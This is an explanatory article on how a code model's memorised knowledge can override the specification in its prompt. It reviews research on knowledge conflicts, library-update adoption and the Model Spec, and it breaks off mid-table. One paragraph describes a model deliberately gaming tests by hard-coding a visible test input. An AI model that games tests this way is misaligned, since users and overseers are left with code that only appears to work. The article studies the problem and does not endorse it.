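# When a code model's prior knowledge overrides the specification it is given

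## What does it mean for a code model's memory to conflict with its specification?

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs from a prompt, in which the user describes the program they want. The prompt often includes a specification of how the code must behave, which may be a design document, the documentation of a software library, or a set of language rules. The model also draws on what it learned from existing code during training. These two sources usually agree. A knowledge conflict occurs when they call for different outputs, and the model then sometimes writes the familiar program instead of the specified one.

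Suppose a specification defines the `median` of an even-length list as the lower of the two middle values, so the correct result for [1, 3, 5, 9] is 3. The usual median function averages the two middle values. A model that saw the averaging version many times in training may write it anyway, and the program will return 4 instead of 3.

Real software uses both definitions. According to the Python documentation's *statistics* page, Python's `median` averages the two middle values, while a separate function, `median_low`, returns the smaller one for people who want an actual data point from their list. In the machine-learning library PyTorch, `median` itself returns the lower of the two, according to the *torch.median* documentation.

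### How a model combines memory and prompt

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the preceding text. A token is a word or part of a word; in code it may be a name, a bracket or an operator. To write a program, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Each prediction therefore depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

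The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text and learns grammar, facts and programming habits. Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what a model learned in training and can produce without help from the prompt. The prompt changes the text the model predicts from, which makes some continuations more likely and others less, but it doesn't change the parameters.

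In the median example the two programs can be identical up to a single token. Say the model has written this much:

```python
s = sorted(xs)
n = len(s)
if n % 2 == 0:
    return
```

The usual median function continues with `(s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2`, the average of the two middle values, while the specified one continues with `s[n//2 - 1]`, the lower of the two. The expressions differ from the first character, which is an opening parenthesis in the usual version and `s` in the specified one. Training has made the parenthesis likely here, and the specification has to outweigh that. Once the model writes the parenthesis, the average is the natural way to continue.

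The model may settle the outcome earlier than this picture suggests. Anthropic traced the internal workings of its model Claude and found that when Claude writes poetry, it picks possible rhyme words in advance and then writes the line to end on one of them. If something similar happens in code, the model could choose between the two medians well before it reaches the bracket.

### A definition of conflict

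Researchers first studied such conflicts in question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues defined them as cases where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training, and created them by swapping the names of people, places and other entities. In October 2025, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues extended the idea to code and defined it more formally in *That's Deprecated!*.

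They split a prompt into a context *c*, which supplies background, and a query *q*, which asks for something. Write M for the model. The memory answer is the model's output for the query alone:

y<sub>PK</sub> = M(q)

A knowledge conflict arises when someone adds a context *c′* whose meaning is incompatible with the model's memory answer to a query *q*. The experimenter runs the model on both, M(c′, q), and classifies the output as memory-based if it matches the memory answer, context-based if it follows the added context, and "other" if it does neither or cannot be assigned to one side.

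In the median example, the query might ask for a Python function `median(xs)`. With no context, the model writes a function that averages the two middle values of an even-length list. The added context is the sentence that defines the median as the lower middle value. On [1, 3, 5, 9], a program that returns 4 is then memory-based, one that returns 3 is context-based, and one that returns 5, the upper middle value, is classed as "other".

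None of these labels implies that an output is correct. If the model's unaided answer contains a bug, the buggy program is still the memory answer. Whether a conflict exists also depends on the model. *ReCon*, a November 2026 paper on question answering, first asks the model each question without any documents, since different models may answer the same question differently. A model that had learned mainly from PyTorch code might write the lower-value median unprompted, in which case the specification would not conflict with its memory.

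Taking M(q) from a single run as the memory answer may record a guess, because a model always produces some output. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a stricter test, which counts an answer as part of the model's knowledge only if the model gives it for every wording of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. For the median, that would mean asking for the function in several ways and checking that the model returned the averaging version each time.

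Many coding queries make no sense without their specification, so there is no useful answer from memory to compare with the answer the model gives when it has the specification. The name `median` is enough for a model to write a program, but without the specification of a company's internal billing module, hardly any task remains. Conflicts are easiest to study where the query has a familiar core, such as a public library, a common operator or a textbook algorithm.

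Context faithfulness is the degree to which a model's output follows the prompt when the prompt and the model's memory disagree. A faithful answer can still be false if the document it follows is false. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses "faithful" in a related sense, for a model that answers when the supplied text contains the needed information and declines when it does not, even if it could have answered from memory.

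### Inputs that separate the two behaviours

A test on [1, 3, 5] can't show whether the model's median function averages the two middle values or returns the lower one. Both versions return 3, so the test passes either way. They agree on every list of odd length, because such a list has only one middle value. They also agree on [1, 3, 3, 9], because its two middle values are equal.

A discriminating input is any input *x* for which f(x) ≠ g(x), where *f* is the remembered function and *g* is the specified one. For the median, these are the lists of even length whose two middle values differ, such as [1, 3, 5, 9]. A pass rate on other inputs doesn't show whether the model used the specification. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out the same problem with geographic questions, where a model can ignore the supplied text and still happen to give the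 right answer.

Outputs can also be sorted by the text of the code, as Bae and colleagues did. When they told the model in the prompt that a function had been removed, they counted a response containing that function as memory-based and a response without it as context-based. They also ran tests, to judge whether the code worked. Searching the text suits their experiment because, in some of their prompts, the replacement function had a new name but an identical implementation, so the computed values could not show which function the model had used.

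Searching for the familiar name would work less well for the median. A model can write code that averages the two middle values without calling Python's `median`, and the search would miss it. A model can also call `median` only for odd-length lists and take the lower middle value for even-length ones. The search would flag that program, even though it meets the specification on every list of numbers.

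### Three sources of conflict

When a library changes after a model's training ends, current documentation in the prompt contradicts the model's outdated memory. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) names updated information as a common cause of knowledge conflicts in general. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of `scipy.histogram` in *When LLMs Lag Behind*. SciPy, a scientific library, removed this function from its main namespace and directed users to `numpy.histogram`. A model trained on data from before the change may keep writing the old call.

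Such changes can follow one another quickly. PyTorch deprecated its least-squares function `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe this history in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* and trace outdated calls partly to old code in the training data and partly to the lack of any information about deprecation when the model writes. Their basic prompts were unfinished code that did not mention the change. An outdated call in response to such a prompt shows that the model's memory is stale, but that memory conflicts with the specification only when the prompt documents the change, as in the experiments of Ashik and colleagues.

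A specification can also give a familiar symbol or name a new meaning. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and, in one condition, exchanged the meanings of common operators. Under the altered rules `+` subtracts, so 2 + 2 is 0. The change isn't visible in the program itself. The remembered and specified meanings of `x + y` give the same result only when *y* is 0, so nearly every sum can show which meaning a model used. The median example is another case of a familiar name with a new meaning.

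The remaining source of conflict is a design that departs from the standard one. For example, a specification might describe a cache, a small store of recently used data, that refuses new items when full. Many caches discard an old item to make room. Because the task as a whole resembles one the model has seen many times, the model may reproduce the familiar design, even though no library has changed and no symbol has a new meaning. Changing the names might not prevent this, because the resemblance is in the structure.

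These sources differ in how easily a programmer will notice the result. A call to a function that no longer exists stops the program with an error when the call runs, but a wrong median or an unwanted cache policy produces no error. Only an input for which the code's behavior differs from the specified behavior exposes it.

### Stipulation and report

Whether a model should follow the prompt depends partly on whether the prompt contains a stipulation, which sets out what to build, or a report, which describes something that exists. Only a report can be false. The sentence "The function `median` returns the lower middle value" is a stipulation if it is a requirement for a new program, and a report if it describes an existing library. As a report, it is true of PyTorch's `median` but false of the one in Python's `statistics` module.

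Philosophers make a similar distinction between stipulative definitions, which give a term a meaning regardless of earlier usage, and descriptive ones, which can be criticized for not fitting how people use the term (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Definitions*, 2008). The specified median is stipulative, so it isn't wrong just because most people average the middle values. In December 2019, a contributor signing as Steven wrote on a Python mailing list that the choice of median is up to the person doing the calculation, and that the low median is not in itself wrong.

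Raymond Turner distinguishes software specifications from descriptions by what people correct when there is a mismatch. If a system doesn't match its description, they correct the description, but if it doesn't match its specification, they correct the system. Turner says a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, which sets out this view, includes his caveat that people do revise specifications, for instance when the system would cost too much or the document fails to capture what the client wanted. As a stipulation, a specification can be unwise or impossible to carry out, but it cannot be false in the way that a wrong page of documentation is.

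The distinction affects how to read experiments. Bae and colleagues introduced the same change in three ways: as a plain fact about Python, as a feature of an imagined language "like Python, except" for the change, and as news about the latest version. Suppose the change removes `sorted`, which Python still has. A program that uses `sorted` is an error in the imagined language, but if the prompt states the removal as a fact about Python, the prompt is wrong and the program runs. Their finding that small Llama 3 models mostly kept to their remembered answers on code therefore combines failures to follow a stipulation with cases where the remembered answer was correct.

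Grammar alone does not show whether a statement describes the code or sets a rule for the agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, discuss the line "Use print() for progress messages" in a project's instruction file. The line is phrased as a command, but in their analysis it describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line, and it goes out of date when the team switches to another method. "Run the tests before you commit", by contrast, is a rule for the agent.

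### Neighbouring problems

The stale instruction file also differs from the central case because the model receives both of the conflicting texts, the file and the project's code. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model learned. In an inter-context conflict, like this one, two supplied texts contradict each other. An intra-memory conflict shows up when a model gives different answers to the same question in different words. The context-memory conflict is the central case in code generation from a specification.

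Missing knowledge differs from conflicting knowledge because the model has learned nothing definite that contradicts the prompt. In a second condition, Thimmaiah and colleagues replaced the usual operators with letters from the Caucasian-Albanian script, which is rare in training data, so a model must learn their meanings from the rules but doesn't have to override old ones. Similarly, the 97 newly introduced functions among the 270 library updates that Ashik and colleagues collected mostly test how a model handles missing knowledge, although it may still use an older function that does a similar job.

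Recent models have large gaps of this kind. In *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about code repositories, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.442 from memory and 0.892 with access to the code. This improvement does not show how the model would behave if the supplied text contradicted something it had learned well.

An ambiguous specification allows more than one reading. If the prompt asks only for "the median", a program that returns 4 on [1, 3, 5, 9] satisfies it, even if the user wanted the lower middle value, 3. The model has to fill the gap from memory, and the remedy is a clearer specification. Work such as *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) treats underspecified tasks as a separate research problem.

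A coding slip is an error in carrying out the intended behaviour. Suppose the model is trying to return the lower middle value but writes `s[n//2]` instead of `s[n//2 - 1]`. On [1, 3, 5, 9] the program returns 5, while the specified result is 3 and the remembered one, the average of the two middle values, is 4. A result of 4 suggests that the model followed its memory. The evidence is stronger if the model also writes the averaging version when the specification is absent and keeps producing it over repeated runs.

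When a model deliberately games tests, it writes a program to pass them without doing the task. The program might contain a branch that returns 3 whenever the list is exactly [1, 3, 5, 9], because that list appears in a visible test. It then passes the test that was meant to expose the familiar median. A new input such as [2, 4, 6, 8] reveals the special case, because the specification requires 4 and a program that averages the two middle values of every other list returns 5.

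## When do language models trust the prompt over what they remember, and when should they?

Researchers who study conflicts in code took their basic experiment from question answering. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues gave a model the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and a passage containing the answer, Germany. They then replaced Germany with Taiwan throughout the passage and asked again. A model that relies on the passage should now answer Taiwan, but this one still answered Germany.

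They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage. Its new answer could be the original one, the substitute, or something else. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of original answers and p<sub>s</sub> the share of substitutes, then

memorization ratio = p<sub>o</sub> / (p<sub>o</sub> + p<sub>s</sub>)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, even though the model had answered all 100 questions correctly before the swap.

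In this 2021 work, Longpre and colleagues tested a model that copies its answer from the passage and versions of T5, which write their answers freely. After further training on Natural Questions, a set of questions with passages, T5 rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time and returned to the original in up to 20% of cases. After training on another set, NewsQA, it returned to the original in up to 75%. The ratio also rose with model size, from 60 million parameters to 11 billion. These figures are now dated, and they partly reflect answers that T5 had seen during the extra training. A more lasting result is that memorised answers almost disappeared once the researchers trained the model on altered passages.

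### How well the model knows the fact

Alongside their code experiments, Bae and colleagues ran two question-answering tests, one on the capitals of countries and one on the winners of Olympic gold medals. In the simplest version, the prompt stated a false answer before the question. The table gives the share of answers that followed the prompt and the share that repeated what the model had said without the false statement. The rest did neither.

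| Llama 3 model | Capitals: prompt | Capitals: memory | Olympics: prompt | Olympics: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 47.7% | 35.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 3B | 7.6% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 0.3% |
| 8B | 0.5% | 99.1% | 76.7% | 9.3% |

Bae and colleagues think the models remember capitals more firmly because capitals are common in training data and Olympic results are rare. That seems right, but the sample is narrow, since each set of 870 prompts came from 30 questions, each paired with 29 false answers. The study also treated a model's unaided answer as memory, but a small model may never have known who won a given event, so some of the Olympic prompts may only have replaced a guess.

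Common programming operations are probably more like capitals than like gold medallists. If the pattern carries over, models will follow a specification least often where it changes something every programmer knows. Larger models relied more on memory in both question-answering tests, but in the code tests the 3B and 8B models followed the prompt more often than the 1B model did.

### Coherence and wording

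Swapping a single name leaves the rest of a passage unchanged. The altered history passage still dates the American declaration of war to April 1917, more than two years into the First World War, which fits Germany, not Taiwan. A text written around the new claim gives fewer such hints. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) note in *DenialRAG* that models often follow a conflicting passage if it is coherent and presented as authoritative, though in their own tests one false document misled eight models to very different degrees. A design document that explains an unusual choice and then builds on it may therefore influence a model more than the effect of a single altered word would suggest.

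In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of false claims. They paired each of 3,462 facts with a false alternative and expressed that alternative in 19 ways, including plain assertion, hearsay, sarcasm and the tone people use with small children. They ran 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analysed the 16 that had learned enough of the facts.

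A model read a statement such as "The capital of France is London", then had to say whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. "No" followed by "yes" counted as following the prompt, and "yes" followed by "no" as keeping to memory. Asking both questions guards against a model that favours "no". Du and colleagues also left out any fact that the model got wrong without the statement, so every case they counted was a real conflict between the prompt and the model's memory. Their context-following rate is C / (C + M), where C is the number of answers that follow the prompt and M the number that follow memory. This equals one minus the memorization ratio.

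Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), suppositions ("Suppose London is the capital of France"), formal language and appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than chance. Hedged claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief ranked lower.

Some of this is correct reading of the prompt. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that answers Paris has not ignored the prompt. With "Suppose London is the capital of France", the reader is meant to take the claim as given. Of the 19 forms, this one is closest to a stipulation, and models tended to accept it, which is encouraging. Still, these were yes-or-no questions about facts, and answering them is much easier than writing a whole program that respects a supposition.

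The evidence on authority is mixed. When Bae and colleagues had a country's president announce the false capital, the 1B model followed the prompt 16.8% of the time, down from 47.7%. Du and colleagues also used reference works, as in "According to the World Factbook", and averaged over many more facts and models. An official announcement may just be a less believable way to introduce a false capital.

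Du and colleagues found that larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the prompt less, and that instruction-tuned models generally followed it less than their untuned versions. Qwen3 was an exception to both patterns. Its tuned models followed the prompt at a high rate at most sizes, and the tuned Qwen3-8B accepted the claim in the prompt 18.1% more than the untuned one. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat a specification.

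### Conflicts in problems with several steps

A program usually applies a rule from its specification as part of other work rather than just repeating it. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can reason with facts that correct their memory. They used 500 chains of questions about people and places, 500 coding tasks and 500 mathematics problems.

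They first broke each problem into the facts it requires. Each coding task required about four, all on the proper use of a library function. They asked the model about each fact ten times and counted the fact as unknown unless the correct answer was the most frequent. The model then attempted the full problem twice, once unaided and once with the facts it didn't know in the prompt. To pass, it had to reach the right answer by reasoning that agreed with every required fact.

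The supplied facts helped some models a great deal on the question chains. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 22.9% to 70.8%, and Qwen-3 1.7B from 4.5% to 83.6%. On code, GPT-4.1-mini rose from 35.9% to 36.8% and Qwen-3 1.7B from 17.4% to 18.3%, both well within the margins of error. Llama-3.2 1B fell from 5.7% to 4.1%, also within the margin.

Not all of those failed programs show memory overriding the prompt. The coding tasks came from an established benchmark, and the models' prior knowledge already covered more of the facts they needed, which left less for the prompt to correct. An "unknown" fact could be one the model had wrong or one it had never learned. The reasoning of o4-mini, a 2025 model that works through problems at length before answering, agreed with all the required facts in 77.0% of coding tasks, but its programs passed the tests in only 40.6%. Many of its programs therefore failed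 even though its reasoning had the library right.

Long prompts caused a separate problem. When Feng and colleagues supplied the unknown facts from 500 questions at once, Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 83.6% to 22.2% on the question chains, while GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8%. A weaker model may miss a rule in a long specification even when it has no strong memory that contradicts the rule.

### When the document is wrong

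So far, answering from memory has counted as the error. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also counted the opposite error, in which a model knows the right answer but gives it up for a wrong one in a document. They collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug dosages, Olympic records and recent news. Each model answered first without a document and then with one that was either correct or altered to contain an error.

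They then measured context bias, which is how often a model follows the document when only its memory is correct, and prior bias, which is how often it sticks to its memory when only the document is correct.

| Model (2024) | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
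| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Wu and colleagues report biases of 15.7% and 2.1% for Claude Opus, half the values given here, apparently because they divide by the total number of cases of both kinds.

All of these models were far more likely to accept a false document than to reject a true one, almost the reverse of what Llama 3 8B did with capitals. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. One is about the year of a census in an Iranian village with eight families, and even a model that remembers the answer is unlikely to be confident in it.

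But across the dataset, models followed a document less often the further its value was from the correct one. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o said 20 mg from memory, while the dataset's correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed a document less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer. Wu and colleagues used these probabilities to help choose between the model's answer and the document's, which improved accuracy.

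A single accuracy score can hide either error. Wu and colleagues point out that a model could score perfectly on a test of rejecting wrong documents by ignoring every document. A model that copied whatever it read would also score perfectly on the Taiwan test. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore measure correction, when the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, separately from resistance, when the document is wrong and the memory is right. They first ask each model three versions of every question and discard facts on which its answers are not consistently right or consistently wrong.

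### Tests of faithfulness

Repeating a document's false claim is an error in *ClashEval* but can be the correct response in FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues released in 2024. According to *aiXamine* (2025), FaithEval has 4,992 question-passage pairs of three types. If the passage lacks the answer, the model should say that the answer is unknown. If documents disagree, the model should report the conflict. If the passage contradicts common sense, the model should follow the passage.

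Models had particular difficulty with passages that contradicted common sense. *HalluLens* (2025), in its summary of the results, notes that they often reverted to common knowledge. This fits the contrast between capitals and medallists, though it seems at odds with the high context biases in *ClashEval*. Models are less likely to follow a passage that contradicts common sense than one that gives a wrong figure for an obscure village, because common sense is among their most firmly established knowledge.

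Later tests have mostly refined the requirement that a model stay within the supplied text. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* pairs two passages that differ only in whether they contain the key information. A model that gives the right answer with both may have taken it from memory. *GRACE* (2026) applies the requirement to each step of a model's reasoning, so every claim must come from the supplied text or follow from it. Checking only the final answer can miss a lapse because, as Feng and colleagues observe, a model can start from an outdated fact and still reach the right answer by coincidence.

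*Thomson* (2026) uses only FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent passages (3,900 items) and relates both kinds to legal work, where a model should abstain if the case materials are incomplete and point out contradictions between documents. Hardly anyone would object to either behavior, but people disagree about whether a model should follow a passage that is clear, complete and false.

### Should the supplied text win?

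Longpre and colleagues thought a model should ideally give the answer substituted into the passage. People supply passages partly because facts change, and a model that relies on what it learned years ago can't reflect those changes. The system's answers are also hard to explain when they don't come from the text it retrieved.

Wu and colleagues disagree, arguing that models should not "blindly repeat information presented in context" and should weigh it against what they know. They mention Google's AI summaries, which included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved erroneous or satirical pages.

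Whether a model should trust the prompt over its memory depends largely on whether the text is a stipulation or a report. The passage about Taiwan is a report, and it is false. If a user wants to know whom the United States fought, Germany is the right answer, but the memorization ratio counts it as a failure. Taiwan is right if the question is about what the passage says. It is also the sensible target if the swap stands in for a real change the model could not have learned, such as a new prime minister, which is the use Longpre and colleagues had in mind. For a drug dose, Wu and colleagues are plainly right that a model should not abandon a correct memory for a misprint.

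A stipulation cannot be false, so the model has no reason to weigh it against memory. The cues that help a model reject false documents would do harm here. A model will be very confident that a median averages the two middle values, so a specification that requires the lower one will look unusual. If the model discounts unusual text when it is confident in its memory, it will write the average in exactly the cases where the specification requires something else. The specification should override the model's memory because it defines what the program has to do. This reason differs from the one Longpre and colleagues gave, since it doesn't require the specification to be newer or more accurate than the model's memory.

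Real specifications are difficult because they mix stipulations with reports. Consider this instruction: "Return the lower middle value. Use Python's `statistics.median`, which does this." The first sentence stipulates what the program should do. The final clause is a report about Python, and it's false because `median` returns the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. A good model would use `median_low` and tell the user why. It would depart from the second sentence to satisfy the first, and it could do so only because it remembered how Python works.

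The best argument against always trusting the prompt is that it leaves a model open to malicious instructions and misinformation, a risk that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Jiang and colleagues found that methods which always adjust a model's word choices in favour of the prompt scored below 6 out of 100 on resistance. Feng and colleagues see the reliable use of trustworthy information as a first step, with the judgement of what to trust coming later. The low resistance scores give some reason to work on both together.

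Sometimes the prompt doesn't make clear whether a sentence such as "`median` returns the lower middle value" describes existing code or states a requirement. A model that can run code can look for an existing function of that name and check whether it returns 3 for [1, 3, 5, 9]. If no such function exists, the sentence is almost certainly a requirement. If the meaning is still unclear and the two readings lead to different programs, the model should ask the user rather than guess.

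A model can flag a surprising instruction and still follow it. For example, it can write the lower median exactly as specified and add that it differs from Python's function of the same name. The note takes a few seconds to read, and if the user made a mistake, it may save them a long search for a bug. But warnings about every unusual choice would soon become a nuisance, especially in a deliberately unusual design.

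### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of the Model Spec, its description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI writes that more capable models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

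*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which OpenAI's Model Spec warns against two errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI.

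In the median example, this is a reason to return the lower middle value and mention the difference, rather than return the average on the assumption that most people want it. Where the specification mistakenly refers to `statistics.median`, the function's stated purpose should count for more than the tool's name, provided the model tells the user what it changed.

Other parts of the Spec bear on the problem less directly. Its chain of command explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October update, says the company preferred such a chain because it did not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. That reason concerns disagreements between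 people, or between people and the model's values, rather than a model's habit of averaging. The new guidance on context is more relevant. In Mowshowitz's summary, a model should use what it knows of the user and the conversation to adapt its work, but not to override the details of a request.

All of this assumes that the model makes a choice. If a model writes the averaging median because those tokens are the most likely continuation, it may have formed no view of what the user wants, and guidance about judgement might not change what it writes. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about the hard cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the document describes intended behaviour, and quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

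## Do models use library changes that the prompt documents?

When a developer upgrades a library and the code model was trained on the old version, the obvious remedy is to paste the new documentation into the prompt. In April 2026, Ashik and colleagues tested how well this works, using real changes to eight Python libraries for data science and machine learning.

They used GPT-5 mini to extract the changes from release notes for versions published after December 2023, later than the training data of the models they tested. Two of the researchers checked each change. They kept 270, of which 118 came from SciPy. In 45 cases, the library had deprecated a function (told users to stop using it) or removed it, and recommended a replacement. Another 128 functions had a new name, new parameters or a new return type, and 97 were entirely new.

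The 11 models were GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen families. For each change, a model wrote a short program to demonstrate the updated function. Some prompts gave only a brief description of the change, such as SciPy's notice to use `numpy.histogram` in place of `scipy.histogram`. Others also included the full documentation, which listed the function's parameters, return type and usage notes.

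Ashik and colleagues scored the programs in two steps:

adoption rate = outputs that adopt the change at least partly / all outputs

executable rate = adopting outputs that run without error / all adopting outputs

A program that calls the recommended function with the wrong arguments still counts as adopting the change. GPT-5 mini labeled which programs adopted the change, and its labels matched human labels in 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. The researchers then ran the adopting programs with the library version that introduced the change.

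When given only a brief description of a library change, models adopted the change in 74.64% of outputs, and 42.55% of the programs that adopted it ran. Full documentation raised the adoption rate to 92.87% and the share of those programs that ran to 66.36%, the largest gain in the study. The smallest model in a family usually adopted the fewest changes, but programs from larger models did not consistently run more often.

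### Why the two rates belong together

Developers care about the share of all outputs that both adopt the change and run, which is the product of the two rates. GPT-4o mini's results on the 128 modified functions show why both rates are needed.

| Prompt | Adopted the change | Adopted it and ran | Executable rate | Share of all 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 121 | 94 | 77.7% | 73.4% |
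| With full documentation | 124 | 87 | 70.2% | 68.0% |

Anyone who looked only at adoption would conclude that the documentation had helped, yet it left the developer with seven fewer working programs.

The executable rate can also mislead, because it covers only the cases where a model adopted the change, and that number differs between models. On deprecated functions with only a brief description, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a higher executable rate than GPT-4o mini (67.7% versus 62.5%). But the DeepSeek model adopted the change in only 31 of 45 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-4o mini, so it produced fewer working programs (21 versus 25).

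A drop of seven programs in 128 could be chance, but CodeLlama-13B's drop is harder to explain that way. On the same modified functions, documentation raised its adoptions from 105 to 119 but cut its runnable programs from 44 to 17. Ashik and colleagues don't explain either decline. Perhaps full documentation leads a model to use more of a function's options, each of which is another chance to make a mistake.

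The other nine models all wrote more runnable programs for modified functions when they had the documentation. Across all models and kinds of change, the number of programs that adopted the change and ran rose from 1,001 (34%) to 1,712 (58%) out of 2,970.

### Why modified functions were hardest

| Change, with full documentation | Average adoption rate | Average executable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed (45) | 94.8% | 77.2% |
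| Modified (128) | 87.1% | 58.2% |
| New (97) | 96.7% | 63.7% |

Replacing a deprecated function usually requires only a different name, often one the model already knows, as with `numpy.histogram`. According to Ashik and colleagues, 27 of the 45 deprecations predate December 2023, so some models may have learned about them in training.

A modified function looks almost the same as before. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library Seaborn. When asked for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 with the bandwidth scaled to 1.5, GPT-4o mini wrote `sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`. That version uses `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` instead of `bw`. Everything before the last argument is correct in both versions, so nothing earlier in the call prompts the model to depart from the old usage.

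Ashik and colleagues suggest that such small changes create the strongest conflict with memory. Their failure analysis gives this some support. In 43.4% of the cases where a model did not adopt a modification, it called the right function but ignored the change to its parameters. The comparison between new and modified functions isn't quite even, though, because any call to a new function counts as adopting it, while a program that uses a modified function has to reflect the modification, which may be a single parameter.

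The gap in executable rates also depends heavily on CodeLlama-13B, whose rate on modified functions was 14.3%. Without that model, the averages are 62.6% for modified functions and 62.9% for new ones. The other models therefore had about as much trouble writing runnable code for functions they had never seen as for functions they remembered in an older form, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

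### How the programs failed

Ashik and colleagues classified the failures that remained under their most elaborate prompt, which added step-by-step reasoning and a self-check. In 195 cases the model did not adopt the change. It ignored the documented requirement in 42.1% of these, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. In 63% of the failures on new functions, the model instead invented a function that did not exist.

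Another 781 programs adopted the change but failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about the function's behaviour caused 16%. Another 47.9% came from syntax errors and similar slips unrelated to the update.

The plainest sign of memory at work is the old function itself, alone or alongside the new one. That makes about 56 cases in 976, or 6% of all failures. The true share is probably higher, since a wrong parameter may be one that the model remembers from an earlier version, and the self-check had told models to look for removed functions. The category of ignored requirements also hides some cases. NumPy 2.0.0 introduced a function called `unique_values`, and the prompt documented it, but GPT-4o mini wrote:

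```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The model used the new function's name for a variable and called an older function with a similar name. Ashik and colleagues count this as ignoring the requirement, although it looks very much like the model relied on its prior knowledge.

In another case, GPT-4o mini passed a nonexistent rule, `'genz-malek'`, to SciPy's new `cubature` function, which computes integrals. The name is probably a misspelling of Genz–Malik, a real integration rule. If so, the model was trying to follow the documentation.

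The results for new functions reflect missing knowledge more than conflict. For the other results, Ashik and colleagues assumed a conflict from the dates. They never ran the models without mentioning the change, so they had no answers from memory to compare with. Their execution test is also weak, because it counts a program that runs without an error as a success even if it returns a wrong value, such as the wrong median.

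The models are old as well. CodeLlama dates from August 2023 and the DeepSeek-R1 models from early 2025, and the experiment works only if all the models' training data predates December 2023. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would perform.

### When the change is incidental to the task

In that study, the models' only task was to demonstrate the updated function. In ordinary work, a developer asks for something else, such as a report or a data filter, and the model needs the changed function only to produce it. The code experiments by Bae and colleagues are closer to ordinary work, and the models in them hardly followed the prompt.

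Bae and colleagues used two standard collections of Python exercises with tests. They let each Llama 3 model solve an exercise unaided and noted which functions and operators its program used. They then gave it the exercise again and told it that Python had removed one of those functions, replaced one of them with another function, or removed one of the operators. The replacement had the old name with `new_` in front, so `sorted` would become `new_sorted`.

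| Llama 3 model | Removed function: prompt / memory | Replaced function: prompt / memory | Removed operator: prompt / memory |
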